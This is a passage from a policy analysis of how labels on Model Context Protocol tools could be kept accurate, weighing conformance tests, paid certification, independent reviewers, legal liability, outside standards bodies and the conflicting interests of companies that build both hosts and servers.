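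The second and third rules would produce more labels but not necessarily more accurate ones, as happened with P3P. Even the fourth rule works only if the directory's tests are good enough to make accurate labeling easier than cheating.

OpenAI also limits its labels to influencing how ChatGPT presents a call to the user, and each server must still enforce its own access rules. A false label therefore matters most when the agent has permission for a call that the user would have stopped.

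The official registry doesn't create that incentive, because it checks who controls a server's name but not how its tools are labeled. A host that connects to a server straight from the registry therefore gets labels that the registry hasn't reviewed. Reviewing them would slow down publication and require staff.

### Conformance tests and certification

MCP has a conformance suite, a set of automatic tests that check whether software follows the specification. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the July release candidate, a proposal that changes the protocol's observable behavior can't become final without a matching test, and the project also uses the suite to score its official software kits. Schema annotations that don't change how software validates messages don't need a test. A plain new hint could therefore probably be added to MCP without one, while the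 `tools/resolve` request in SEP-1862 would need one.

Such tests could fix some problems with little effort, such as the Python kit's failure to fill in the defaults. If the specification required kits to fill them in, a test could catch this failure in any official kit, and every host built on those kits would benefit.

Testing whether hosts act on labels would be harder, because MCP mostly leaves that to each host and doesn't define what counts as a trusted server. A conformance suite also can't verify that a label is accurate just by checking its format.

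Certification would address accuracy directly. An organization would compare a server's labels with its behavior and let the author display a certificate. Many hosts could rely on the same review, so each host's makers wouldn't have to repeat it. At the $500 per review assumed earlier, reviewing each of the 18,748 registry servers that Bharti followed once would cost about $9.4 million, or about $1.2 million for each of the foundation's Platinum members if they split it equally.

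But certificates would soon go out of date. Reviewing again every server that changed during Bharti's three-month study would cost another $2.3 million. It would make more sense to certify only widely used servers, or those that handle money or sensitive data. This would leave out many small authors, whose labels a host has the least reason to trust.

A certifier that depends on fees from authors has a reason to be lenient, and TRUSTe's privacy seal did not indicate which sites had valid policies. If a large host pays instead, it can choose the standard the certifier applies. Either way, the certifier has to settle cases that MCP's schema leaves open, such as whether a payment is destructive. Its handbook could then become the definition that authors follow, even though the core maintainers never voted on it.

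### Independent reviewers and liability

A looser arrangement would let several reviewers publish signed statements about a server's labels, and each host would choose which reviewers to trust. Stacklok, a software company active in this market, proposes something close to this in *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems*. It argues that curated registries could check annotations against source code and so become a "trust broker" for hosts. A company could then safely base its rules on the checked labels.

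This avoids giving one certifier control over the system. A host could require two agreeing reviews before skipping prompts for a payment server. Review works best for local servers with published code. Stacklok's claim that a reviewer can verify a read-only label is too strong for a remote server, which may not be running the published code.

Hosts would also need a common format for the statements. Each statement would have to identify the server's version, the definition of each label and the tests the reviewer ran, and reviewers would need a way to withdraw a mistaken statement. None of the accepted or final proposals in the Model Context Protocol index defines such a format. A group of reviewers could start with a private field or an experimental extension, but they would have little business if the most popular hosts accepted only reviews from their own directories.

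Legal liability would make an author pay for harm caused by a false label. Its main advantage is that nobody has to inspect thousands of accurately labeled servers in advance. Liability might deter an established company from labeling a dangerous tool read-only so that its customers see fewer approval prompts.

It would do less about anonymous or careless authors. Many publish free software in their spare time and couldn't pay for a lost customer database, and an anonymous author may be impossible to find. An author could also argue that MCP describes annotations only as hints, so the host's makers were wrong to rely on one. The victim would then have to show that an accurate label would have prevented the loss, which is difficult if the user routinely approved every prompt.

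Liability for false labels also gives authors a reason not to label their tools. A cautious company's lawyers might recommend leaving every tool unlabeled or marking all of them destructive, and users would then face prompts for harmless calls. A directory could avoid this by contractually requiring each author to provide complete labels and take responsibility for their accuracy. The directory would also know who the author was. Regulators would still have to decide whether to pursue false labels outside directories, and the lack of action over false P3P policies isn't encouraging.

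### Standards bodies outside MCP

Governments and formal standards bodies have no vote on MCP's labels. The roadmap includes plans to coordinate with two IETF working groups, but on agents' identities rather than on what their tools may do.

W3C offers an example of broader review. One of its community groups is developing WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. According to minutes from W3C (2026), the group was ready in June 2026 to ask W3C's architecture, privacy and security groups to review the design. If MCP sent a proposed label through a similar process, people who hadn't worked on it could look for unclear definitions before thousands of authors started using it.

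A public body could give labels a legal weight that MCP's maintainers can't. Standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are mostly voluntary, but government agencies and companies can write them into contracts. In the European Union, a product that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. A definition of "read-only" in either kind of standard would give buyers and courts something firmer to rely on than MCP's labels, which are only hints. But official standards often take years, while MCP's maintainers plan a new release every six months, so a public body would probably do better to define a few stable categories, such as deletion and payment, than to copy MCP's current fields.

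### Companies on both sides

Several of the companies that shape MCP's labels build both hosts and servers. One worry is that they will choose labels that suit their own products and leave everyone else to adapt. OpenAI's definition of an open-world tool already differs from the MCP maintainers' explanation. OpenAI didn't need to win a vote to give authors who want their tools in ChatGPT a good reason to follow its definition, even if the resulting labels mislead other hosts.

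A company in this position could also favor its own servers. It might skip confirmation prompts for them because it trusts their labels, while asking users to confirm every call to a competitor's server. Some of that difference would be justified, since a company knows more about its own code. But an outsider would find it hard to tell caution from an attempt to make the competitor's product more annoying. Independent reviews would help if hosts applied the same standard to their own servers.

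The Model Context Protocol maintainers present the companies' double role as an advantage. As hosts, the companies need labels that help them explain risks to users, and as server developers, they need labels that other companies' hosts will honor. They also have experience that a committee of outsiders would lack, including with the production problems that led GitHub and OpenAI to propose SEP-1913.

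That experience is a good reason to give these companies a large part in the design, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone, because they don't see every problem equally well. GitHub could assign engineers to add and test labels on 97 tools, but someone who maintains a small mail server alone may find ten new fields too much work. A large company can also pay staff to attend meetings. Working-group leaders must commit two to three hours a week, and ordinary members need three months of sustained participation before they can vote.

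The project does have rules to limit this. Group leaders must represent different perspectives fairly and recruit people from a range of organizations. When a group can't resolve a dispute, the core maintainer who steps in shouldn't work for the same company as either side. In its charter, the interest group also promises to collect practical examples from server and host developers, but the charter doesn't mention the users who have to answer the prompts.
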